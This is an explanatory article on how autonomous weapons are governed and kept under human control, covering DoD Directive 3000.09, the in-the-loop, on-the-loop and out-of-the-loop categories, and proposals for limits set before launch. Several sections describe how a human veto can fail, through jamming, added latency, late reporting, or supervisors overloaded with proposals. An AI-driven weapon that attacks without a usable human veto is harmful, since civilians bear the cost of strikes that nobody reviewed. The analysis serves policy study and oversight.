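# Runtime authority controls for autonomous weapons

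## What autonomous weapons are and which rules govern them now

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A runtime authority control is any mechanism that grants or refuses a weapon permission to act while it is operating. Burak Oktenli set out a proposal under that name in two articles for the Modern War Institute in June and August 2026, though the problem he addressed is older than the name.

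Suppose an operator launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and strikes when it finds a target or receives one. The operator has assigned it to strike enemy rocket launchers in one valley. Jamming cuts the radio link, and while the munition is still circling, its camera picks up a vehicle that its software classifies as a launcher. Nobody on the ground can see the image, approve the attack or call it off. The munition still has the power, warhead and guidance it needs to strike, but what permits it to do so?

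### The steps of an engagement

Armed forces describe an attack as a sequence of steps, which soldiers often call the kill chain. First, a sensor detects an object against its background. Identification then determines what type of object it is, such as a launcher, and tracking follows it as it moves or passes behind trees. Next, a person or a machine decides to attack it. Firing follows, which for a loitering munition means the final dive, and the last step is to assess what the strike hit. Strictly, an engagement runs from the decision to the effect, and the earlier steps prepare for it.

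Software already does much of this work. The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy, lists functions that a weapon may automate and still count as only "semi-autonomous". The weapon's software may acquire, identify and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target.

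*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are routine in Ukraine. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 munition could pursue a selected target after the data link had dropped. The article also describes AI in the Iran war automating, or advising on, steps before and after the shot. People remain involved, though. CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical strike by one first-person-view drone in Ukraine, including a commander who decides whether to engage.

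### Where the definition draws the line

That decision is where the directive separates one kind of weapon from another. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects for itself. Speed, range and the cleverness of the software play no part in the test. (The familiar talk of a human in, on or out of the loop sorts weapons in much the same way, by what a person can still do.)

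By this distinction, the munition over the valley is semi-autonomous if the operator marked that particular launcher before the jamming began, because a person selected the target. If the operator told it only to look for launchers, it is an autonomous weapon, because the munition selects the target itself. The airframe and the code could be identical in both cases. The directive's glossary counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a general class of target or a model of tank.

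The directive is harder to apply when a group of targets disperses. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. A person selected the formation, but the directive does not settle how closely the tanks must stay together for the drones to be allowed to attack them individually. If the swarm then kills the wrong people, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

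A weapon's category depends on how it is used as well as what it can do. Anduril's Altius drones can, by some metrics, run a whole mission unaided. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort, which makes the Altius semi-autonomous in use. By contrast, the Israeli Harpy could find and destroy radar emitters by itself from the early 1990s, and it arguably met the definition of an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon later wrote.

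### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment here means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it, and the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term that varies with the weapon and the setting. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is.

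Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. If the system is later changed, they must test it again to confirm that the changes have not weakened critical safety features.

Another duty matters more for a weapon already in the air. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. A jammed munition cannot get that input, so it must stop if it can no longer stay within those constraints. The directive names degraded communications among the causes of failure, but losing contact does not by itself trigger this duty, and the directive sets no separate rule for a weapon that has lost contact. A munition approved to hunt launchers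 in that valley until dusk, and still inside the valley at noon, could therefore attack without radio contact and without breaching this clause.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against incoming objects, and non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons that act only against equipment.

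The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only weapons with no mode in which their makers intend them to work autonomously. A munition that waits for its operator's command while the link holds, but picks its own targets if the link fails, for example because of jamming, would therefore need senior approval because of that fallback mode alone.

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need. As worded, the waiver covers only the review, so the general duties still apply, including the duty to stop or ask. But under a waiver, senior officials do not check that the design can stop or ask. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

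These rules do not ban any class of weapon. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He added that it does not cover early science and technology work either. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging.

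Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the department applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. At the time of the revision, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic thought that nobody appeared to have used the review yet.

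The directive ties AI in weapons to the department's plan for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts. The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey suggests that oversight after deployment is weak, but it does not measure compliance with the directive itself, because the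 ten projects included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage.

### Which version is in force

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 was due for replacement by now. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for weapons policy that keeps pace with AI and respects the chain of command, and a separate clause is meant to stop commercial suppliers from disabling systems that troops rely on. It does not prescribe new definitions or a new approval process.

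The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. As of 5 December, no new text had been published and no news outlet had reported one. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in effect since 25 January of that year, is therefore the latest known version and, as far as the public record shows, the one in force. An unpublished revision is possible. By law, the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but that notice need not be public. In April the department revised a related document, its doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing it. The change became public only when Bloomberg obtained the text, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

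### Why autonomy is spreading

The revised doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, and states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets by itself. Just Security was also unaware of any reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons.

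Speed is one reason to make weapons more autonomous, but jamming is a more immediate one, as the war in Ukraine shows. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides there, according to CSIS, and nearly all of them depend on a continuous link to an operator who flies them, finds the target and triggers the strike. Electronic warfare can cut that link, as can hills, distance or the curve of the Earth, and most drones then drift off course or fall. To keep a drone working without the link, engineers have to automate some of the operator's work on board, first navigation and then target recognition, and each addition brings the weapon closer to choosing its own targets.

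The quadcopters that attacked airfields deep inside Russia in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 were partly autonomous. Operators picked the target groups on their screens, while onboard software could adjust a drone's path after it lost the signal. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that appeared in February 2025, seems to go further. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. CSIS gives contradictory accounts of Russia's progress. It writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but a few pages later it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The safer conclusion is that Russia has used in combat a drone built to complete an attack by itself, but its record of doing so is uncertain.

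The US government has responded by reorganising. On 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would gather scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that an internal memo of 30 November sets 7 January 2027 as the latest date for naming a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability.

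The command does not exist yet, and accounts differ on whether creating it requires new legislation. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* holds that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though its commander would need Senate confirmation and its special budget and buying powers might need legislation. The second account seems sounder because it cites the statute and a precedent, Space Command in 2019. Congress may not help in any case. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the command has weak prospects in the annual defence bill. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

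### Whether targeting software is itself a weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote the CSIS paper, think it is out of date to picture an autonomous weapon only as something that flies. Software that coordinates individual drones merges sensor feeds, assigns targets to particular drones and determines when to strike. They expect it soon to do so without an operator's approval. If the test for an autonomous weapon is selecting and engaging targets, they argue, this software will meet it as fully as any munition. They say the revised directive should therefore cover any "agent" that selects and engages targets, whether it sits inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere.

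The argument is strong because it keeps the directive's own test and would only require officials to apply it wherever the choice is made. The directive currently excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which could leave out a targeting program. But the proposal's breadth is a problem. The paper's formal definition covers software that can both select and engage targets, while the accompanying explanation covers any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which could include a program that only sorts surveillance video. Just Security favors clarifying the definitions over rebuilding them, but it also expects the same pressure on them as weapons become parts of a connected network. In the example of the munition over the valley, if a distant program put the launcher on its list, a rule that covers only the munition would apply just to the last step of a choice that software made elsewhere.

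Governments can restrict whether such a weapon is developed, whether forces receive it for operational use, and what it may do once it is operating. Directive 3000.09 governs development and fielding through formal approvals by named officials. For the weapon in operation, it sets required results, above all that the weapon stay within its bounds or else stop or ask for operator input. It does not specify which component checks those bounds or what happens when the result of a check arrives late. The jammed munition may have passed both reviews years ago, but a runtime authority control determines whether it may dive on a particular vehicle at a particular time.

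## Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

The oldest way to control a weapon's attacks is to require a person's permission. Officials, soldiers and campaigners sort weapons by whether they still need that permission, and describe the person as in, on or out of the loop, which is the cycle of observing, making sense of the scene, deciding and acting.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without a person who could approve or stop the attack in time. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined the three positions in almost the same way. It defined the last more narrowly, as a weapon that needs no human input at all, but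 also counted some supervised weapons as out of the loop "because the supervision is so limited". The definition above likewise includes supervised weapons if the supervisor could not act in time.

Directive 3000.09 defines its categories without using the "loop" terms. The table shows how the Congressional Research Service matches the two sets of terms. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, however, that the categories overlap, because the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also includes supervised systems. The Pentagon therefore treats a weapon with a human on the loop as a type of autonomous weapon rather than an intermediate category.

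| Position of the person | Closest category in the directive | If the person says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon | The weapon holds |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon attacks |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous weapon without effective supervision | The weapon attacks, and no answer could arrive in time |

The loop terms differ from the directive's definitions in other ways. Strictly, a human in the loop approves each attack, but the directive requires only that an operator has selected the target or the specific group. An operator who selects a formation of eight tanks and sends eight drones makes one decision, and the drones then carry out eight attacks. The definition of a supervised weapon is also weaker than the phrase "on the loop" suggests. Designers must let operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur",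 which limits total harm. A gun that fires one mistaken burst before its operator stops it could still meet that definition if officials regard one burst as acceptable.

American officials have added to the confusion. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official made much the same claim five years later, saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

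The Congressional Research Service (2026) had concluded the opposite in March. It said the "human judgment" that the directive requires does not amount to a human in the loop, because the weapon can operate autonomously once a person has decided to deploy it. The directive's text supports this reading, because it defines and regulates weapons that need no further input after activation. The official's statement holds only if being in the loop means having deployed the weapon and being accountable for it, a definition that would also cover landmines.

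### When the person says nothing

In-the-loop and on-the-loop control can look identical on a screen, since both show the operator a target and let them approve or reject it. They differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond, perhaps because they are busy with another weapon, are unsure or have been hit, or because the link is jammed.

Suppose the munition over the valley reports a launcher and receives no reply. With the same hardware and operator, its next action depends on the type of control. With a human in the loop, it keeps circling because it cannot attack without approval, and the launcher may drive away or fire. With a human on the loop, it dives because it can attack unless the operator stops it.

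The consequences of a failure therefore depend on the human's role. A broken link or a distracted operator loses a target when the human is in the loop, but can kill people whom nobody meant to attack when the human is on the loop. Engineers can make the weapon default to inaction, so that it holds or aborts when authorisation is missing or late. But holding fire can also be dangerous, since a ship that waits for permission while a missile approaches may lose its crew.

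An enemy can benefit from jamming a weapon's communications whether the weapon needs human approval to attack or only the absence of a veto. Jamming prevents the first kind from attacking. With the second, it stops the supervisor from intervening, but the attack can still proceed. A force that expects heavy jamming therefore has an obvious reason to let weapons attack unless a supervisor vetoes the attack, and that reason is unrelated to how well the software chooses targets.

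A weapon that offers both in-the-loop and on-the-loop settings adds another hazard. An operator who mistakes the second for the first will assume that the weapon won't attack without approval, when it will attack unless the operator stops it. The directive addresses this by requiring the interface to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, and to give feedback on the system's status.

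### Whether a veto can arrive in time

A veto is worth something only if it can take effect before the harm does. After a weapon's report appears on the screen, the supervisor has to notice it, judge it and send a stop order, and the weapon then has to obey. The condition for a usable veto is:

*time to notice + time to judge + time to transmit + time to stop < time until the effect is irreversible*

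Both sides count from the moment the report appears. The point of no return depends on the weapon. A bullet cannot be recalled once it leaves the barrel, while a munition that can pull out of its dive can be recalled until shortly before impact.

Suppose the munition over the valley has a working link this time, and a human on the loop. It reports a launcher and will hit it 40 seconds later unless someone objects. The supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice the report and 15 to judge the picture. The stop order takes 2 seconds to arrive, and the munition needs 3 to break off. These illustrative figures add up to 25 seconds, so the supervisor can veto the strike with 15 seconds to spare.

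If one design choice changes, so that the munition reports only when it begins its dive, 8 seconds before impact, the supervisor no longer has time for the 25 seconds of work. The supervisor still has a stop button and the manufacturer can still advertise a human on the loop, but the veto is nominal, and the human is out of the loop by the definitions above.

An enemy can bring about the same result by slowing the link instead of cutting it. If interference adds 10 seconds to every message, the report in the 40-second case reaches the screen with 30 seconds left, and the stop order takes 12 seconds instead of 2. The supervisor then needs 35 seconds but has only 30.

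Meeting the condition shows that a refusal could arrive in time, but it does not show that anyone has thought about the attack. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a statement in which the US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons made this point. The delegation argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the machine's recommendations exercises little if any judgment. It concluded that direct control and good judgment are different things and that automation can sometimes serve judgment better, which suited its government. The premise is sound even if one rejects the conclusion, but how carefully people review recommendations in practice is an empirical question.

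For a weapon with a human in the loop, the same steps determine whether an approval comes soon enough to be useful. A late approval only means losing the target, but an approval can also become outdated. If a bus pulls up beside the targeted launcher after the operator approves the strike, only a veto while the weapon is in flight can save the passengers. A weapon that needs approval at the start may therefore still need a person on the loop until impact.

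### One supervisor and several weapons

So far the supervisor has had one weapon to watch. Suppose instead that ten weapons each propose one attack every two minutes and that each review takes 30 seconds (these figures are again illustrative). Together the weapons send five proposals a minute, but one supervisor can review only two. That supervisor can keep up with at most four weapons, which send two proposals a minute, and only if the proposals arrive evenly spaced and the supervisor never looks away.

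Of the five attacks the ten weapons propose each minute, three go unreviewed. With a human in the loop, a proposal that gets no response waits or lapses, so the ten weapons together attack no faster than four would. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead, so 60 per cent of the attacks happen without review.

The force could assign more supervisors, and three would cover the work with a little time to spare. It could also shorten the reviews. A lone supervisor who spends 12 seconds on each proposal instead of 30 can keep up with all ten weapons. A commander under pressure for results will find this option tempting because it adds no expense and the log will still show that a person reviewed every attack.

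A veto that works for one weapon at a time can also fail when several weapons need judging at once. If two munitions from the 40-second example report at the same instant, the supervisor notices both after 5 seconds, finishes judging the first at 20 seconds and the second at 35. The stop order reaches the second munition at 37 seconds and would take effect at 40, the moment of impact.

The Register (2018) described a project that aimed to let one person supervise four drone missions at once. That number matches the figure of four above only by coincidence. How many missions one person can handle depends on how often each requires a decision, and four surveillance flights may require none in an hour.

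### Weapons that fit the categories badly

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships use against incoming missiles, entered service in 1980. According to Sari (2026), it searches for and detects threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the engagement. POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences and notes that these systems can react faster than a human operator.

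Such a gun has a human on the loop if the crew can switch it out of automatic mode. But the crew probably has little real chance to veto firing at any single missile, because the gun is automated to react faster than people can. In practice, the crew controls when automatic mode is on and whether it stays on after a mistake. The directive's phrase about unacceptable damage suits this looser control well. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* has more difficulty with it. The report stated in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and classed automatic defences as "precursors", although by its own test a gun that fires too fast for its supervisor to intervene should count as fully autonomous. The difference most people seem to feel between a ship's gun and a hunting drone lies in what they shoot at and where, and the loop categories do not record either.

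The Harpy is an Israeli munition that searches for and attacks radars. Nobody selects the particular radar before launch or approves the attack once the Harpy finds one. The human is out of the loop unless someone can call off the attack in flight.

Accounts of the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun made by Samsung, differ. Firlej and Taeihagh divide a weapon's functions into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. They write that the gun, which they call the SGR-1, uses motion detectors to target autonomously but that a person has to fire it, so a human is in the loop. POST, without naming a model, says that fixed guns trialled in South Korea can automatically aim and fire at approaching people or vehicles. The two accounts may describe one gun with two settings, or different guns. If the automatic setting exists and the maker intends armies to use it, the gun would count as autonomous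 under the directive however its crew normally runs it, though South Korea is not bound by American policy.

Guided munitions are nearly the reverse of that gun. In Firlej and Taeihagh's scheme, they move and trigger by themselves, but a person does the targeting. A drone that completes its attack after the operator has chosen the target and lost the link is in the same category. A human was in the loop because a person approved the attack on that specific target. The directive likewise classes even "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures meant to make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, has only the chosen targets in view.

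Once the link drops, though, nobody can call the drone back. The label records that a person made the choice but does not cover the minutes that follow, when the target may move in among other vehicles. If the drone then follows the wrong one, the attack that takes place is not the one the operator approved.

### How a weapon changes category during a mission

A weapon can pass through all three positions in one flight. Suppose a munition has a good link to its operator, and its software waits for the operator's approval before every attack, so a human is in the loop. Ten minutes later, several launchers appear at once, and the operator changes the setting so that the munition attacks unless the operator stops it. A human is now on the loop. Five minutes after that, jamming cuts the link. If the software continues under that setting, the human is out of the loop, even though nobody chose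 this and nothing on board has changed.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming interferes. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* describes the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that uses computer vision to find and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry. Because the list specifies categories rather than particular targets, a drone that strikes something on it that no operator has seen is acting as an autonomous weapon in the directive's sense, even if an operator chose every target on its previous flight.

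The same article describes a failure whose cause is uncertain. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. According to Western officials, the Latvian military discussed the theory that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly because jamming had confused them. If so, the drones' software replaced the target the operators had chosen. But jamming alone could also have pushed the drones off course without the software choosing a new target.

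The directive classifies weapons by design and intended use, so a weapon's classification stays the same even when the person's position in, on or out of the loop changes. However, it forbids combatant commanders to use or modify a weapon outside the terms of its exemption from senior review without specific approval. That rule clearly covers a commander who takes a supervised system meant for defending a base and sends it out to find and attack targets. The rule is harder to apply when enemy jamming changes the person's position, since the commander did not order the change but could have foreseen it.

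### Moves away from approving each attack

According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June, the US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. That would move people from in the loop to on the loop, where an action goes ahead unless someone intervenes. The remark that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems" goes further, since such systems would have no human monitor.

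These passages appear in a new chapter on the future of targeting and do not authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions made with AI but does not provide any. An appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking, and under the doctrine commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot easily check how the warnings and the ambitions fit together.

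Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". This statement is compatible with nearly everything in the doctrine, because it does not specify which decisions are critical and because a commander can be in charge of a decision without making it, as a ship's captain is in charge of what the Phalanx does in automatic mode. The official also said, more specifically, that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, but that claim concerns what the AI does at present. The department has not promised to keep a person in the loop in the strict sense, which would mean that no weapon attacks until someone approves that attack.

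British ministers are reconsidering the same point. The Financial Times reported in late May 2026 that some officials want human involvement in choosing targets to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, and then that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. These statements conflict if taken literally, but the newspaper understood the first as describing normal practice and the second as an exception.

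Carns's argument from adversaries is stronger for some weapons than for others. A navy that waits for approval to fire at an incoming missile may lose the ship, so the enemy's speed is reason enough not to wait. If the target is a launcher that will sit in a valley for ten minutes, there is time for a 30-second review as long as the link holds. The pressure to remove the person then comes from jamming, which an enemy can do whether or not its own weapons have people in the loop. Carns's example of missiles that "fly forward and identify targets and strike them" suggests that Britain already accepts some attacks that nobody approves individually.

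He maintained that his views matched existing policy, and the policy's wording arguably supports him. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Britain told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but it defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A weapon that picks its own targets falls outside that definition if officials judge the human involvement appropriate to the context. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the paper that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, though doing so could strain the law on responsibility and the protection of civilians.

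The British government began a review of its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February 2026. It used to hold that existing humanitarian law was enough to regulate autonomous weapons, but it has since joined a consensus at the United Nations on preparing a new instrument on how that law applies to them, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The instrument's legal form is still open, and a binding protocol is one possibility. The government's wording on human involvement has not changed. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, repeated the phrase about context-appropriate involvement in an answer to Parliament. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the British plans over human control and civilian casualties, and adds that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. Without such records, it would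 be hard to find out whether attacks made without human approval had killed more civilians than those a person had approved.

The British phrase also does not specify when the involvement must happen. A commander who chooses the area, the hour and the type of target before launch, and then has no further contact with the weapon, could satisfy it.

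## Human control through limits set before launch

Some military writers would say that this commander is fully in control. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell after firing it, so it controls the shot by choosing the round, the aim point and the moment to fire. On this view, a person controls an autonomous weapon mainly through advance limits, which are the bounds a commander sets before launch on target type, area, time and conditions.

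### The case for control before launch

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. He thinks people debating the issue focus too much on the last moments of a strike, and that there is always a human in the loop if the loop covers everything from design to launch.

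Deveraux wants the Pentagon to write down what a commander must do before activating an autonomous weapon, and to accept those steps as the human judgment that its policy requires. Certified operators would plan the mission, and a commander with the right authority would approve it. The staff would work through a checklist of restrictions covering flight paths, engagement areas, how long the weapon may go without human contact, which targets it may attack in each phase of the operation, and why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon. Investigators would follow up any attack that went wrong.

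In one of Deveraux's scenarios, loitering munitions monitor an enemy supply route. They are allowed to attack a convoy of three or more vehicles, or a bulk fuel carrier, during the hours of a friendly offensive. They continue if communications fail, and he accepts that strikes could then happen without anyone knowing at the time. Much therefore depends on how the staff worded the limits, because three civilian lorries driving together would count as a convoy unless something else in the order excluded them.

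Deveraux's definition of control has the same fault as the Pentagon official's claim that a human has always been in the loop. The definition would cover even landmines, which Deveraux cites as a precedent, so it doesn't distinguish a careful mission from a reckless one. The checklist is more useful because a staff can complete it well or badly.

The Lieber Institute's *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022), by the Norwegian law scholar Camilla Cooper, makes a similar case without redefining anything. Armed forces already limit what soldiers may attack, and Cooper would give machines the same limits. Target lists name what a force may attack, and no-strike lists exclude places such as hospitals. Rules of engagement limit the circumstances further, for instance by allowing attacks only on people who are actively attacking. Commanders can also approve a target for a limited time, so that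 approval expires before the target's status is likely to change.

Before a strike, staff measure the distance from the target to the nearest civilians, and the shorter it is, the more senior the officer who must approve. A machine cannot weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, so Cooper would let it attack only if the expected harm to civilians was zero or very low. The machine would cancel the attack if unidentified people came within range of the blast. This works as long as the sensors can see the people, so it would not protect a family inside a house.

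### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence units have long worked under standing orders of this type. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at targets positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything not positively identified as friendly. The commander chooses the status to suit the threat and the surroundings, and the crew then needs no separate approval for each shot. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, proposes extending these orders to autonomous weapons.

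The article would allow "tight" or "free" for a weapon hunting warships in the Taiwan Strait, in a declared conflict zone with little civilian traffic. In downtown Tehran it would impose "hold", which for an autonomous weapon means a human in the loop who must authorise each attack. The other two orders let the weapon attack within limits set in advance. This system is attractive because a commander explicitly chooses each status and would have to answer for the results of choosing "free".

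The comparison is weaker where identification is in doubt. An unidentified merchant ship is a permitted target under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight". A crew member who distrusts the screen can hold fire, whereas in an autonomous weapon "positively identified" means only that the software's classification passed some threshold. A commander can also tighten a crew's status by radio when a fishing fleet sails into the area, but a munition that has lost its link keeps the last status it received.

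### Directives modelled on medical ones

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems, modelled on the advance care directives used in medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used these to refuse treatments, such as tube feeding, that they might face once they can no longer decide for themselves. Under Devitt's proposal, a commander with time to think would authorise a system's actions for a later period when nobody can intervene, because events move too fast or too slowly for human attention or because the system is out of contact.

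The commander would sign the directive only after working through the mission with lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists. They would rehearse it at a human pace, for example by slowing down a cyber defence or speeding up a long undersea patrol. The directive would describe the system, the terrain and weather it is approved for, the permitted missions and their parameters, and the applicable legal obligations. It would record the commander's goals and appetite for risk, and state how responsibility is divided between the manufacturer and the commander. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and record-keeping.

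Devitt limits the directive's permission to a specified period. She also takes two tests of validity from medicine, that the signer was mentally capable and had adequate information, so a commander who saw only selected facts has not really consented. Both tests apply to the moment of signing. In flight, the weapon would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, but Devitt gives no express rule that permission lapses when none of them fits, which a usable directive would need.

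The analogy is also strained because a patient signs for what doctors may do to the patient, while a commander signs for what a weapon may do to other people, who have not consented. Devitt concedes that commanders do not risk their own bodies but argues that they risk legal blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused wrongful harm. Those risks give commanders a reason to take signing seriously, but they do not mean that the people affected have consented.

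Devitt reports that medical directives also have a poor record. Much of the evidence does not link them to the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every possible change. She answers that designers can restrict a machine to the few functions for which planning does work. Even so, a medical directive guides a relative or doctor who can see the patient, while a jammed munition has no one in that position to interpret its directive. Devitt claims only that if a force is justified in using an autonomous weapon, it should write a directive first.

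### The usual limits and a test for them

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, sorts control measures into three groups: limits on the weapon, limits on the environment where it is used, and measures that let a person supervise and intervene. Only the third group needs a working communications link. The table applies the usual advance limits to the munition over the valley.

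| Limit | What the commander fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | What the weapon may attack | Rocket launchers, no other vehicles |
| Area | Where it may search and strike | The valley, except the village |
| Duration | When permission begins and ends | Noon until dusk |
| Scale | How many attacks, and how large | One strike |
| Environment | What must be true of the surroundings | No civilians on the road |

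A commander can set an area or an hour by order, but the condition in the last row, that the road stays empty, depends on the people who live there. Troops could close the road if they control it.

In the 1990s the US Air Force and Army worked on a small munition that would search an area for ground targets by itself. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary whom Deveraux quotes, said this was because leaders feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area or mission length grew.

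Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, turns such concerns into a test of whether a weapon is under meaningful human control. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, scores three things:

- **Time:** how long the weapon could go on to strike after people lose the ability to abort or divert it.
- **Geography:** how large an area it could strike in, and whether that area is open sea or a crowded city.
- **Discernment:** how well it can tell targets and their surroundings apart, and how much it must check before attacking.

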